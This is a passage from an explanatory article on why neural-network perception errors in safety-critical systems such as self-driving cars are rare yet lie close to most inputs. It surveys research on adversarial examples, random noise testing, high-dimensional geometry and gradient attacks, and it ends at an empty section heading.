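# Why neural-network errors in safety-critical perception are rare but dense, and why training reduces but does not eliminate them

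## What does it mean for errors to be rare but dense?

Neural-network perception uses trained networks to turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of a machine's surroundings. Self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems depend on it. On most perception tasks, a good network is right on the great majority of test images, so its errors are rare. Researchers also call these errors "dense" in two different senses, both of which are compatible with an excellent test score. In the first sense, almost every ordinary image lies very close to one that the network gets wrong. In the second, errors are concentrated in a small region or an unusual kind of scene, where the network may fail more often than it succeeds.

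### What the network computes

A camera image reaches the network as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard practice dataset, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) also uses colour images of 221 by 221 pixels, each a list of 146,523 numbers. Mathematically, each image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in its list, usually called pixel space.

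An image classifier is a function from such points to a fixed set of labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k is the number of labels. The network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. An object detector can be wrong in more ways because it outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, list false positives (an object that is not there), false negatives (a missed object) and wrong estimates of size or location, among others.

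The function contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. Engineers collect labelled images and choose a loss, a formula that gives a larger number the worse the network's output matches the correct label. An optimisation algorithm then changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images. Afterwards, the engineers run the network on a test set, which they kept out of training, and the share it gets right is its clean accuracy. They usually keep another batch, the validation set, for choices they make during development. An inference is one run of the trained network on one input, and a bad inference is one whose output is wrong.

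Test accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy in use only if the test images follow the same data distribution as the images encountered in use, meaning that each kind of input is as likely to appear in one as in the other. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) stress in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that developers have only a finite sample of the distribution, and the way they gathered the sample may have skewed it.

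How rare errors are depends heavily on the task. Tabacof and Valle's MNIST network got 0.8% of test digits wrong. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best classifier cited in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) was wrong about 9% of the time.

### From a wrong output to an accident

In a car, other components act on the detector's output. A tracker links detections across video frames to follow each object and estimate its speed. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An error endangers people only if its effects persist through all of these steps. Sämann and colleagues therefore distinguish an *error*, which is a measurable malfunction of the network, from a *failure*, which is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as braking for no reason. In an example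 from Abrecht and colleagues, a network mistakes an unfamiliar road sign that requires stopping for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops and the error causes no failure.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) shows where detection errors stop mattering in one braking controller. The controller places every detected object on the road and keeps those that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide in front of the car. It calculates how hard the car must brake to stop 2 metres behind the most constraining object, then uses that figure to pick one of three commands: keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. Two different object lists have different consequences only if they lead to different commands. Cong and Luong ran the same detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 frames of recorded driving. The switch changed the braking loss, their score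 for how badly the command fitted the scene, in only 273 frames, about 8%. In some of those frames, the better detection produced the worse action. In one, the high-resolution run detected a bus that the low-resolution run had missed, but the position estimate wrongly put the bus in the car's path, and the controller braked hard. The frames included no night or rain, so the 8% describes fairly easy conditions.

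Where an error happens and how long it lasts also matter. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that standard detection scores penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They scored errors by the braking or steering each would demand. A phantom object that appears for one frame adds almost nothing to this score. One that stayed in the tracker's output for 19 seconds, some 20 metres ahead of the car, accumulated about 26 km/h of unnecessary slowing, although it called for only mild braking at any moment. Across two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. Those thresholds are a judgement, and the recorded scenes could not react to the car, so the range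 is more useful for sorting errors than for measuring safety.

Most bad inferences are harmless, so a network's error rate alone is a poor guide to how often a car will crash. The error rate can also understate risk. Safety engineers usually treat risk as exposure (how often a situation comes up) multiplied by severity, and as Abrecht and colleagues note, a rare event with severe consequences can weigh as much as a common one with mild consequences. An ordinary loss function counts every image equally, regardless of how severe the consequences of an error would be.

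### The error set and three ways to measure it

The error set E contains every input x for which the network's label f(x) differs from the correct label c(x). The inputs considered are all the images the network could receive, including those no one has ever taken, except for the many images in pixel space that are meaningless static and so have no correct label.

The most familiar measure of E is its probability under the data distribution:

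μ(E) = P(x ∈ E)

μ(E) is the chance that the network gets an input wrong when that input is drawn at random from the distribution. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a network's probability of failure in the same way, as the frequency of incorrect responses over an endless run of random inputs. "Failure" there means what Sämann and colleagues call an error. An ordinary test score estimates μ(E), and errors are rare when μ(E) is small.

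Another measure is how close the errors lie to ordinary inputs. The distance between two images is commonly defined in two ways. The *largest pixel change* is the biggest difference between the images at any single pixel (the L∞ or maximum norm). *Euclidean distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, as in school geometry but with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

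The largest pixel change and the Euclidean distance can rank two changes to an image differently. In an MNIST digit, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a largest pixel change of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Flipping one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. The uniform shift is therefore smaller by largest pixel change but larger by Euclidean distance. Neither measure matches human eyesight very well. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) observes that the largest pixel change is the same whether a faint alteration affects one corner pixel or the whole picture. A claim about small changes means little unless it specifies the distance measure.

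With a distance chosen, write d(x, E) for the distance from x to the nearest point of E, and let ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget, be the largest change under consideration. The quantity of interest is

P(d(x, E) ≤ ε)

or the chance that a randomly drawn input has a wrong answer within ε of it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, put the puzzle of this field in these terms: for very accurate networks μ(E) is small, and yet most inputs are very close to E. When P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) is near 1 for a small ε, the network has *nearby errors*.

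The remaining measure is the error rate within a group of inputs, such as all images of cyclists at dusk. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the fraction of images in the group that the network misclassifies, and pairs it with the group's *error coverage*, the fraction of all errors that fall inside the group. A high error rate may matter little if the group's coverage is tiny, but high values of both suggest a problem worth fixing.

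The group G cannot be chosen by error alone, because the misclassified images themselves form a group with a 100% error rate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) therefore requires that the group's average loss exceed the overall average by a set margin, and that the group be as coherent as possible, so that a person can say what its members have in common. A network has *clustered errors* if it gets a large share of the inputs in a coherent group of this kind wrong.

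### One test score, four different networks

Suppose a network has classified 1,000,000 images and got 1,000 of them wrong. Its error rate is 0.1% and its clean accuracy is 99.9%.

Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 errors fall in one group of 1,000 images, say those showing a vehicle lying on its side. The error rate in that group is 600 / 1,000, or 60%, and its error coverage is also 60%. The other 999,000 images share the remaining 400 errors, a rate of 0.04%. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, since the group is only a thousandth of the data, but a driver who comes upon an overturned lorry faces a 60% chance of a bad inference. Fixing all 600 errors would raise clean accuracy from 99.90% to 99.96%, a change that is easy to overlook in a table of results.

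Suppose instead that the 1,000 errors are spread evenly over all kinds of scene, but that 90% of all images have a misclassified image within ε. The 1,000 errors do not have to be close to 900,000 other images, because the nearby errors can be anywhere in pixel space, and hardly any of them are among the million images collected. Even the small MNIST format, with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey per pixel, allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, a number with almost 1,900 digits, so a million samples leave nearly all of the space unexamined.

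An attacker who could find every nearby error would reduce this network's accuracy from 99.9% to 10%. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. *Robust accuracy* is the accuracy that remains under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget.

Nothing prevents a network from having both problems or neither. In the table, 0.2% stands in for any small figure.

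| How the 1,000 errors lie | Overall error rate, μ(E) | Images within ε of an error | Error rate in group G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, few images near an error | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 600 of them in G, few images near an error | 0.1% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Spread out, most images near an error | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 600 of them in G, most images near an error | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |

A test that reports only the overall error rate cannot separate these four networks.

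### Where the phrase comes from

The pairing of "rare" with "dense" goes back to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every network they studied and every image they tried. One of their MNIST networks had a test error of 1.54%, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misclassify every training image. For AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, the average over 64 examples was about 0.0065, too faint for a person to notice.

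Neural networks classify new images well, which seemed to contradict the observation that virtually every image has a misclassified input near it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a "possible explanation", that adversarial inputs might have extremely low probability, and so almost never turn up in a test set, yet be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", and so lie near virtually every test case. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs appear, but later writers have sometimes repeated the suggestion as a finding.

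The analogy is to the rational numbers, the numbers that can be written as fractions. They are "dense" in the number line, which in mathematics means that there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Yet a number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, because the rational numbers have a total length of zero.

Tanay and Griffin turned this into an explicit classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly, so it scores 100% on randomly drawn numbers. It correctly labels π as positive, but it labels 22/7, which differs from π by about 0.001, as negative. It also mislabels 355/113, which is within 0.0000003 of π. In the notation above, μ(E) = 0 while P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) = 1 for every ε greater than zero. The 2013 suggestion that errors are both rare and dense is therefore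 at least logically consistent, though Tanay and Griffin went on to ask why training would ever produce such a strange rule.

In experiments on real networks, almost every input has an error within one fixed distance ε. This is weaker than mathematical density, which requires every input to have errors arbitrarily close to it.

"Dense" took on its other meaning soon afterwards. Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial images are isolated points or belong to larger regions. For each of three classifiers, they made 125 adversarial images, added random noise to each one 100 times at every noise level, and recorded the labels. The wrong label disappeared altogether only when the noise was considerably stronger than the change that had created the adversarial image. They concluded that many such images lie in "relatively dense regions of the pixel space", meaning that a large share of the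 points around them are misclassified too. If errors were dense in the way the rational numbers are, random noise would almost always remove them, just as a small random change to 22/7 almost always produces an irrational number.

That usage also extends from small patches of pixel space to recognisable kinds of input. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), for example, reports that models often make systematic errors on rare subsets of data. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) describes a similar pattern in ordinary software, where many studies independently found that the inputs that make a faulty program fail tend to form contiguous blocks or strips and are less often isolated points.

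A classifier can have errors near every input without having clusters of errors, and the reverse is also possible. Tanay and Griffin's classifier has errors arbitrarily close to every number, but its error rate is zero on every interval, however short. Conversely, a detector could miss every overturned lorry and still have no wrong answer within ε of any other scene. To find that fault, someone would have to test the detector on pictures of overturned lorries, because searching for small harmful changes to ordinary images would never expose it.

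## Why do random tests miss errors that lie close to almost every input?

A random test adds noise to a test image many times and checks whether the network's label changes. On most image classifiers it rarely does, even when the noise is several times larger than a deliberate change that would fool the network. An image can change in thousands of independent directions, and only a few of them lead to an error within a short distance. Random noise is spread across all the directions, so it moves the image only a tiny amount along those few, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into one of them.

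### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number independently follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real pixels are not distributed this way, but the assumption makes the arithmetic exact. Suppose also that the error set E is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and that its probability μ(E) is 0.1%.

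An input's position along w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, is a standard Gaussian number whichever way w points. A standard Gaussian exceeds 3.09 one time in a thousand, so an error rate of one in a thousand puts the boundary 3.09 from the centre. A typical input lies much further out, at about √3072 = 55.4, because its squared length is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each. But almost all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. The median input sits at 0 along w, so a change of 3.09, or 5.6% of the input's length, moves it into the error set.

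In the notation of the previous section,

P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) = Φ(ε − 3.09)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. A budget of 3.09 reaches an error from half of all inputs, and a budget of 5.42, still under 10% of the typical length, reaches one from 99% of them. The errors are both rare and nearby.

A random change ten times as long as the deliberate one, with length 30.9, almost never crosses the boundary. In n dimensions, a random change of length r typically moves an input only about r/√n along any one direction, here 30.9 / 55.4 = 0.56. The median input must move 3.09 toward the boundary to cross it, which is 5.5 times the typical movement. This happens with a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or once in 70 million tries. At a thousand tries per second, a tester would wait about 19 hours for one crossing on one image. To cross the boundary one time in six,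 the random change would have to be 171 long, three times the length of the image itself.

Some inputs start much closer to the boundary than the median input. Averaged over all inputs, the same random change ends in an error about 0.35% of the time. A noise test would therefore show the error rate rising from 0.1% to 0.35%, but would not reveal that a change a tenth as large could produce errors on half of all inputs.

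Even a large reduction in the error rate moves the boundary only slightly farther away, and adding dimensions makes the same distance a smaller share of the input's length. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates and for two other image sizes, MNIST digits (784 numbers) and the usual ImageNet input (150,528 numbers).

| Error rate, μ(E) | Distance from the centre to the boundary | Share of typical length, 784 numbers | 3,072 numbers | 150,528 numbers |
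|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 11% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 17% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 21% | 10.8% | 1.5% |

Making errors a million times rarer does not quite double the distance to them.

Unlike the rational numbers, the half-space is one solid region. If an attacker pushes an input 3.09 past the boundary, random noise of length 30.9 will move it back across only once in 70 million tries. This fits Tabacof and Valle's finding that wrong labels often persist under noise stronger than the change that produced them. Random search can miss even a large, solid error region because nearly all random steps from an ordinary input run almost parallel to the region's boundary.

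### Noise against attacks on real networks

The argument about random steps does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a single input at distance d from a flat boundary and a random point from the ball of radius r around it. They prove that the random point lands on the other side with probability at most

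½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

The number of dimensions n is in the exponent, so the probability falls exponentially as images get larger. For d/r = 1/10 and n = 3,072, the formula gives about 10⁻⁷, a little above the exact value calculated earlier.

This also requires the input to be some distance from the boundary. In another model, Sutton and colleagues split a ball into two halves, one for each class, and separate them by a gap. If the gap is zero, typical points lie so close to the boundary that random noise pushes a steady share of them across it in any number of dimensions, but if the gap has a fixed width, that share goes to zero as dimensions are added. A safety margin around ordinary inputs is desirable, but it also makes random tests miss the errors beyond it.

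An attacker can calculate the direction toward an error instead of searching for it. The gradient of the loss shows how a slight change to each pixel value would affect the loss. If the boundary is flat, the gradient points straight across it, so the attacker needs one calculation instead of 70 million guesses.

Sutton and colleagues compared gradient-based and random changes on real images. For each correctly classified image, they tried 256 lengths from 0 to 5 along the gradient direction and recorded the shortest that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length. They counted the image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed the label, which is a lenient standard for random testing.

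Each traffic-sign network was trained to tell apart two of six visually distinct classes from a German benchmark. Each CIFAR-10 network was likewise trained on two of that dataset's ten classes of small colour photographs. The ImageNet results come from two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, run on 20,480 images. The traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 columns give medians over several two-class problems, and all figures are for test or validation images.

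| | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 2,700 | 3,072 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Correctly classified images that the attack flipped | 77% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Of those, flipped by noise at 2 times the attack's length | 0.36% | 0.17% | almost none | almost none |
| At 5 times | 5.1% | 2.6% | almost none | almost none |
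| At 10 times | 36% | 41% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Attacks succeeded on 77% of the traffic-sign images, but noise of twice the attack's length flipped only 0.36% of those. A person would notice some of these attacks, since the average attack changed its most affected pixel value by 4% to 31% of the full range, depending on the pair of signs. The share of images open to attack also varied by pair, from 33% to 95%. The attacks on ImageNet were fainter. For both networks, attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 10% of the range flipped more than 93% of images.

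Random noise was least effective at flipping the largest images, as the formula predicts, but it flipped images far more often than it would if the boundary were flat. In 3,072 dimensions, noise five times as long as the distance to a flat boundary has a chance below 10⁻²⁷ of crossing it on each try, yet 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 images flipped within 2,000 tries. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single line, so the real distance to the boundary may be shorter than the recorded one. Another is that real boundaries bend, and noise this strong reaches other parts of them. In one cat picture, noise at ten times the attack's length shifted some pixel values by more than the full range from black to white. The flat-boundary approximation describes the area close to an image and becomes unreliable farther away.

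There is good independent evidence that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) restricted attackers to k randomly chosen directions out of n. If the boundary is flat, such an attacker can use only a fraction √(k/n) of the best direction, so success should depend on ε√(k/n), where ε is the attacker's budget measured as Euclidean distance. An attacker with a quarter of the directions would need twice the budget. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the budget this way, the success curves for different values of k almost coincided on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A version of the formula that measures the budget as the largest pixel change worked equally well. Random noise amounts to the extreme case k = 1, so if the boundary is flat, it needs √n times the budget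 of an attacker who can use every direction. That is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for an ImageNet one.

### Why training on noise helps so little

If random noise seldom exposes these errors during testing, it should seldom expose them during training either. Sutton and colleagues retrained networks on nine CIFAR-10 pairs, adding fresh noise to each image every time they used it. In the strongest version, they shifted every pixel value by a random amount, up to the full range in either direction.

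Average test accuracy over the nine pairs fell from 93.3% to 84.1%, but the gradient attack could flip an average of 90% of correctly classified images both before and after. Mild noise, of up to a tenth of the range, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point and left 94% of images open to attack. Successful attacks became longer as the training noise grew from mild to strong. Sutton and colleagues suspect a selection effect in which a less accurate network misclassifies the images closest to the boundary, so the attack is never tried on them.

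The experiment used small networks and one dataset, so it does not rule out every use of noise. Some certification methods average a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image, which changes the classifier. But plain noise is a very inefficient way to find or remove nearby errors one image at a time.

### When nearly every point is close to the error set

The calculations so far addressed why noise misses a boundary, assuming that one lies close to the input. A separate body of theory offers a possible explanation for why the boundary is close. It relies mainly on *concentration of measure*, the fact that in some high-dimensional spaces nearly every point is close to any set that is not tiny.

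Sutton and colleagues model two classes as balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart. Points are spread evenly through each ball and classified by which side of the plane midway between the centres they fall on. In three dimensions the balls overlap almost completely, and the rule is wrong about 46% of the time. In 10,000 dimensions it is wrong fewer than two times in a million, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies in a very thin layer around the parallel plane through its centre. For the same reason, more than 99.999% of points lie within 0.1 of the wrong side.

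Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, turned this into a theorem about any classifier. They define α(b) as the largest possible probability that an input lies further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. A space is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even for small b.

1. Suppose that at most half of all inputs lie within b of the error set E. The other inputs then make up a set, S, with at least half the probability.
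2. By the definition of α, only a fraction α(b) of inputs can lie further than b from S.
3. Every point of E lies further than b from S, so μ(E) is at most α(b).
4. If μ(E) is in fact larger than α(b), the supposition was false, and more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

Applying the definition again to the half of the inputs just found shows that a somewhat larger budget reaches an error from almost every input. For many well-known spaces, including the sphere and a suitably scaled Gaussian, α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²n) for constants k₁ and k₂. The budget needed to reach an error from half of all inputs is then about √(ln(k₁/μ(E)) / (k₂n)). This budget shrinks as dimensions are added and, because of the logarithm, grows only slowly as errors become rarer.

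The theorem requires that the classifier make some errors on inputs from the data distribution and that the distribution be concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of real images is concentrated.

### The concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues built a dataset to compare theory with trained networks. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The network must classify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million other random points.

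Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors with an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so every point it reached was a valid input with the same correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may still have existed.

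They also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. The error set that keeps the greatest average distance from other points is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, and this gives an average distance of at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An error rate of 0.1% in 3,072 dimensions gives 3.09 / 55.4 = 0.056, the same 5.6% as in the Gaussian case. For an error rate of one in ten million in 500 dimensions the limit is 0.23, so the first network's 0.18 was not far short of the best that any network that accurate could achieve. Across 60 further networks of three designs, the measured distances stayed close to the limit. On this dataset, then, the networks did not have unusually badly placed errors. Given their error rates, they could hardly have done better, and the only way to push errors much further off was to make far fewer of them.

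### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Spheres and Gaussians are much more regular than photographs. A theorem by Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2019) comes closer to images, since it concerns inputs in the unit cube, where every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it as follows. Take a class i to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume, and let Uᵢ be the highest value of that class's probability density. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

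1 − Uᵢ e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This result applies even to a perfect classifier, because any change of label counts, including a correct one where the altered image really belongs to another class. If a class were spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, Uᵢ would be 10, and at least 93% of its members would lie within a distance of 1 of another label. In 3,072 dimensions, a distance of 1 is a faint change, with a root mean square of about 0.018 per pixel value.

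The formula is informative about imperceptible changes only if Uᵢ is moderate. If the images of a class used slightly less than the full range of each pixel value, say 90% of it, the class would occupy 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, and Uᵢ would be at least 10¹⁴⁰. The formula would then give a negative probability, and so no information, until the change reached about 0.18 per pixel value, which would be visible.

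Ambar Pal and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility. They call a class localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the results, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, and such a classifier is guaranteed to exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

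Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the first condition on three sets of images, of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. They calculated the volume of a box fitted around each class and aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. The average seed class filled about e^(−0.80n) of a unit volume at 32 by 32 pixels and about e^(−2.91n) at 96 by 96. At those volumes, Shafahi's formula would yield nothing until the change reached at least half the full brightness range per pixel value. The volumes are rough estimates, because each class had too few images to fill a box in thousands of dimensions, and the team added flipped, rotated and cropped copies. But the conclusion allows for large errors in the estimates, because the formula needs a mean squared change of about 0.25, while successful attacks had changes of around 10⁻⁴ or less.

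Real classes are therefore localised, so the theorems that show nearby errors are inevitable do not apply to them. Yet Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks were easier to fool at high resolution, even though localisation is stronger there. They trained 192 networks, including some with defences, on the same pictures at four sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had got right. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell from the smallest pictures to the largest by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated images.

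How much easier the attacks became depends on the measure. The largest pictures contain 39 times as many numbers as the smallest, so the total Euclidean length of the required change grew, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. If an attacker only enlarged a low-resolution change along with the picture, its length would grow by a factor of √39, or about 6.2. If the boundary stayed at a fixed Euclidean distance, as in the Gaussian half-space, the length would not grow at all. The results for real networks fall between these two cases, so higher resolution helped attackers more than enlargement alone would, but less than the half-space model suggests.

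At 400 pixels, the change needed to force a particular wrong label was only 1.5 to 2 times as large as the change needed to cause any error, averaged over the possible labels. An ordinary picture is thus close to regions with many different wrong labels.

### What the geometry leaves open

The explanation of why random tests miss nearby errors is better supported than the explanation of why those errors are nearby. It assumes nothing about how images are distributed, only that the boundary is close to the input and roughly flat there, and experiments with restricted attackers support this on three standard datasets. Trying more random noise is therefore a poor way to follow up a test that found nothing. To learn whether there are errors nearby, a tester has to search for them, usually with gradients.

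For real images, localisation removes the proof that the errors are inevitable, but nobody has shown that real classes are also far enough apart for the errors to be avoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that checking this for natural images is generally intractable, and they leave open how much of the vulnerability comes from geometry, the data or the design of neural networks. According to Godfrey and colleagues, Shafahi's analysis also suggests that, for Euclidean budgets, an attack's success should not depend on how many directions the attacker may use, but in their experiments it clearly did. They do not call this a contradiction, since the theory gives only inequalities.

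The concentric spheres show most clearly that high dimension alone does not put errors close to almost every input. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on them, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes. Each axis has one coefficient, and the network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. Trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, it reached a perfect solution, with no errors anywhere. Trained on one million points, it again made no errors in 20 million random tests, but well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. A random point has its length spread over all 500 axes, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can find an error by shifting the point towards a few axes with bad coefficients, so that their effects no longer cancel out.

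Both cases used the same dimension, spheres and network design, and differed only in the training data. The training objective also mattered. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect set of coefficients and kept training it, the average loss fell, but within 1,000 training steps the attack found errors again.

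## What in the learning process puts errors so close?

An ordinary training loss does not measure how far the training images are from the nearest error, so training can make the loss very small while that distance stays very small. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this: networks add up thousands of small pixel effects, their decision boundaries tilt towards the data, they fit wrong labels exactly, they rely on faint patterns that people ignore, and they assign most of pixel space confidently to one class or another. These explanations overlap, and none accounts for all the evidence alone.

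### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If x is the image, w the list of weights and η a change to the image, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each value with a positive weight increases by ε and each value with a negative weight decreases by ε. Each of the n pixel values then contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The rise therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, even though none of them changes by more than ε.

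Moving each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step, 1/255 of the range, affects the score as much as switching 12 average pixel values from black to white. For an ImageNet input, the equivalent is switching 590 values. Steps in random directions have far less effect because they mostly cancel out.

Engineers build neural networks mostly from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for linear classifiers should therefore work on neural networks too. Their *fast gradient sign method* calculates the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changing each pixel value in an ImageNet photograph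 by about one brightness step altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time.

These experiments also led the researchers to reject the rational-number analogy, in which errors fill pixel space in fine pockets. They moved an image steadily along the attack direction and recorded the network's scores. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of step sizes (ε). An attacker needs only a roughly correct direction and a large enough step, so the errors must occupy broad regions.

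Broad error regions help to explain why an adversarial example made for one network is often misclassified by another, even one with a different design or different training images. If two networks have learned similar weights, the same change pushes both towards an error, and their error regions overlap. If the regions were tiny, two networks would share errors only by coincidence. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by altering images of digits to attack a deep network, then running a linear classifier on the same images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit, of the nine possible, 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for a much less linear network, built from units that respond only near particular points. The linear account explains a good deal of the agreement but, as they acknowledged, not all of it.

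### Evidence against the linear account

Many networks are *piecewise linear*, meaning that pixel space divides into pieces and the network is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every piece along a straight line between two images. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece.

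They found many pieces between the two. In one set of normally trained networks, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction (the middle half of results fell between 0.99 and 1.76). The gradient along the way differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had as few as one-fifth as many pieces along comparable lines, so the more robust networks were more linear. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear.

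These measurements rule out a single linear formula connecting an image to its adversarial version, but many small effects could still add up to an error. A network's slope can vary widely along a line while most of the pixel changes keep pushing towards an error. Godfrey and colleagues' experiments with restricted attackers are also consistent with a boundary that is nearly flat close to the image.

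Tanay and Griffin objected to the arithmetic itself. The effect of the attack grows in proportion to n, but so does the ordinary score w·x, so their ratio need not change. To check, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels. Such changes are plainly visible, unlike the ones that fool deep networks.

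They also built a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person could not name the class of that image either. High dimension and linear behaviour are therefore not enough to put errors close to the data.

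### How a boundary can tilt towards the data

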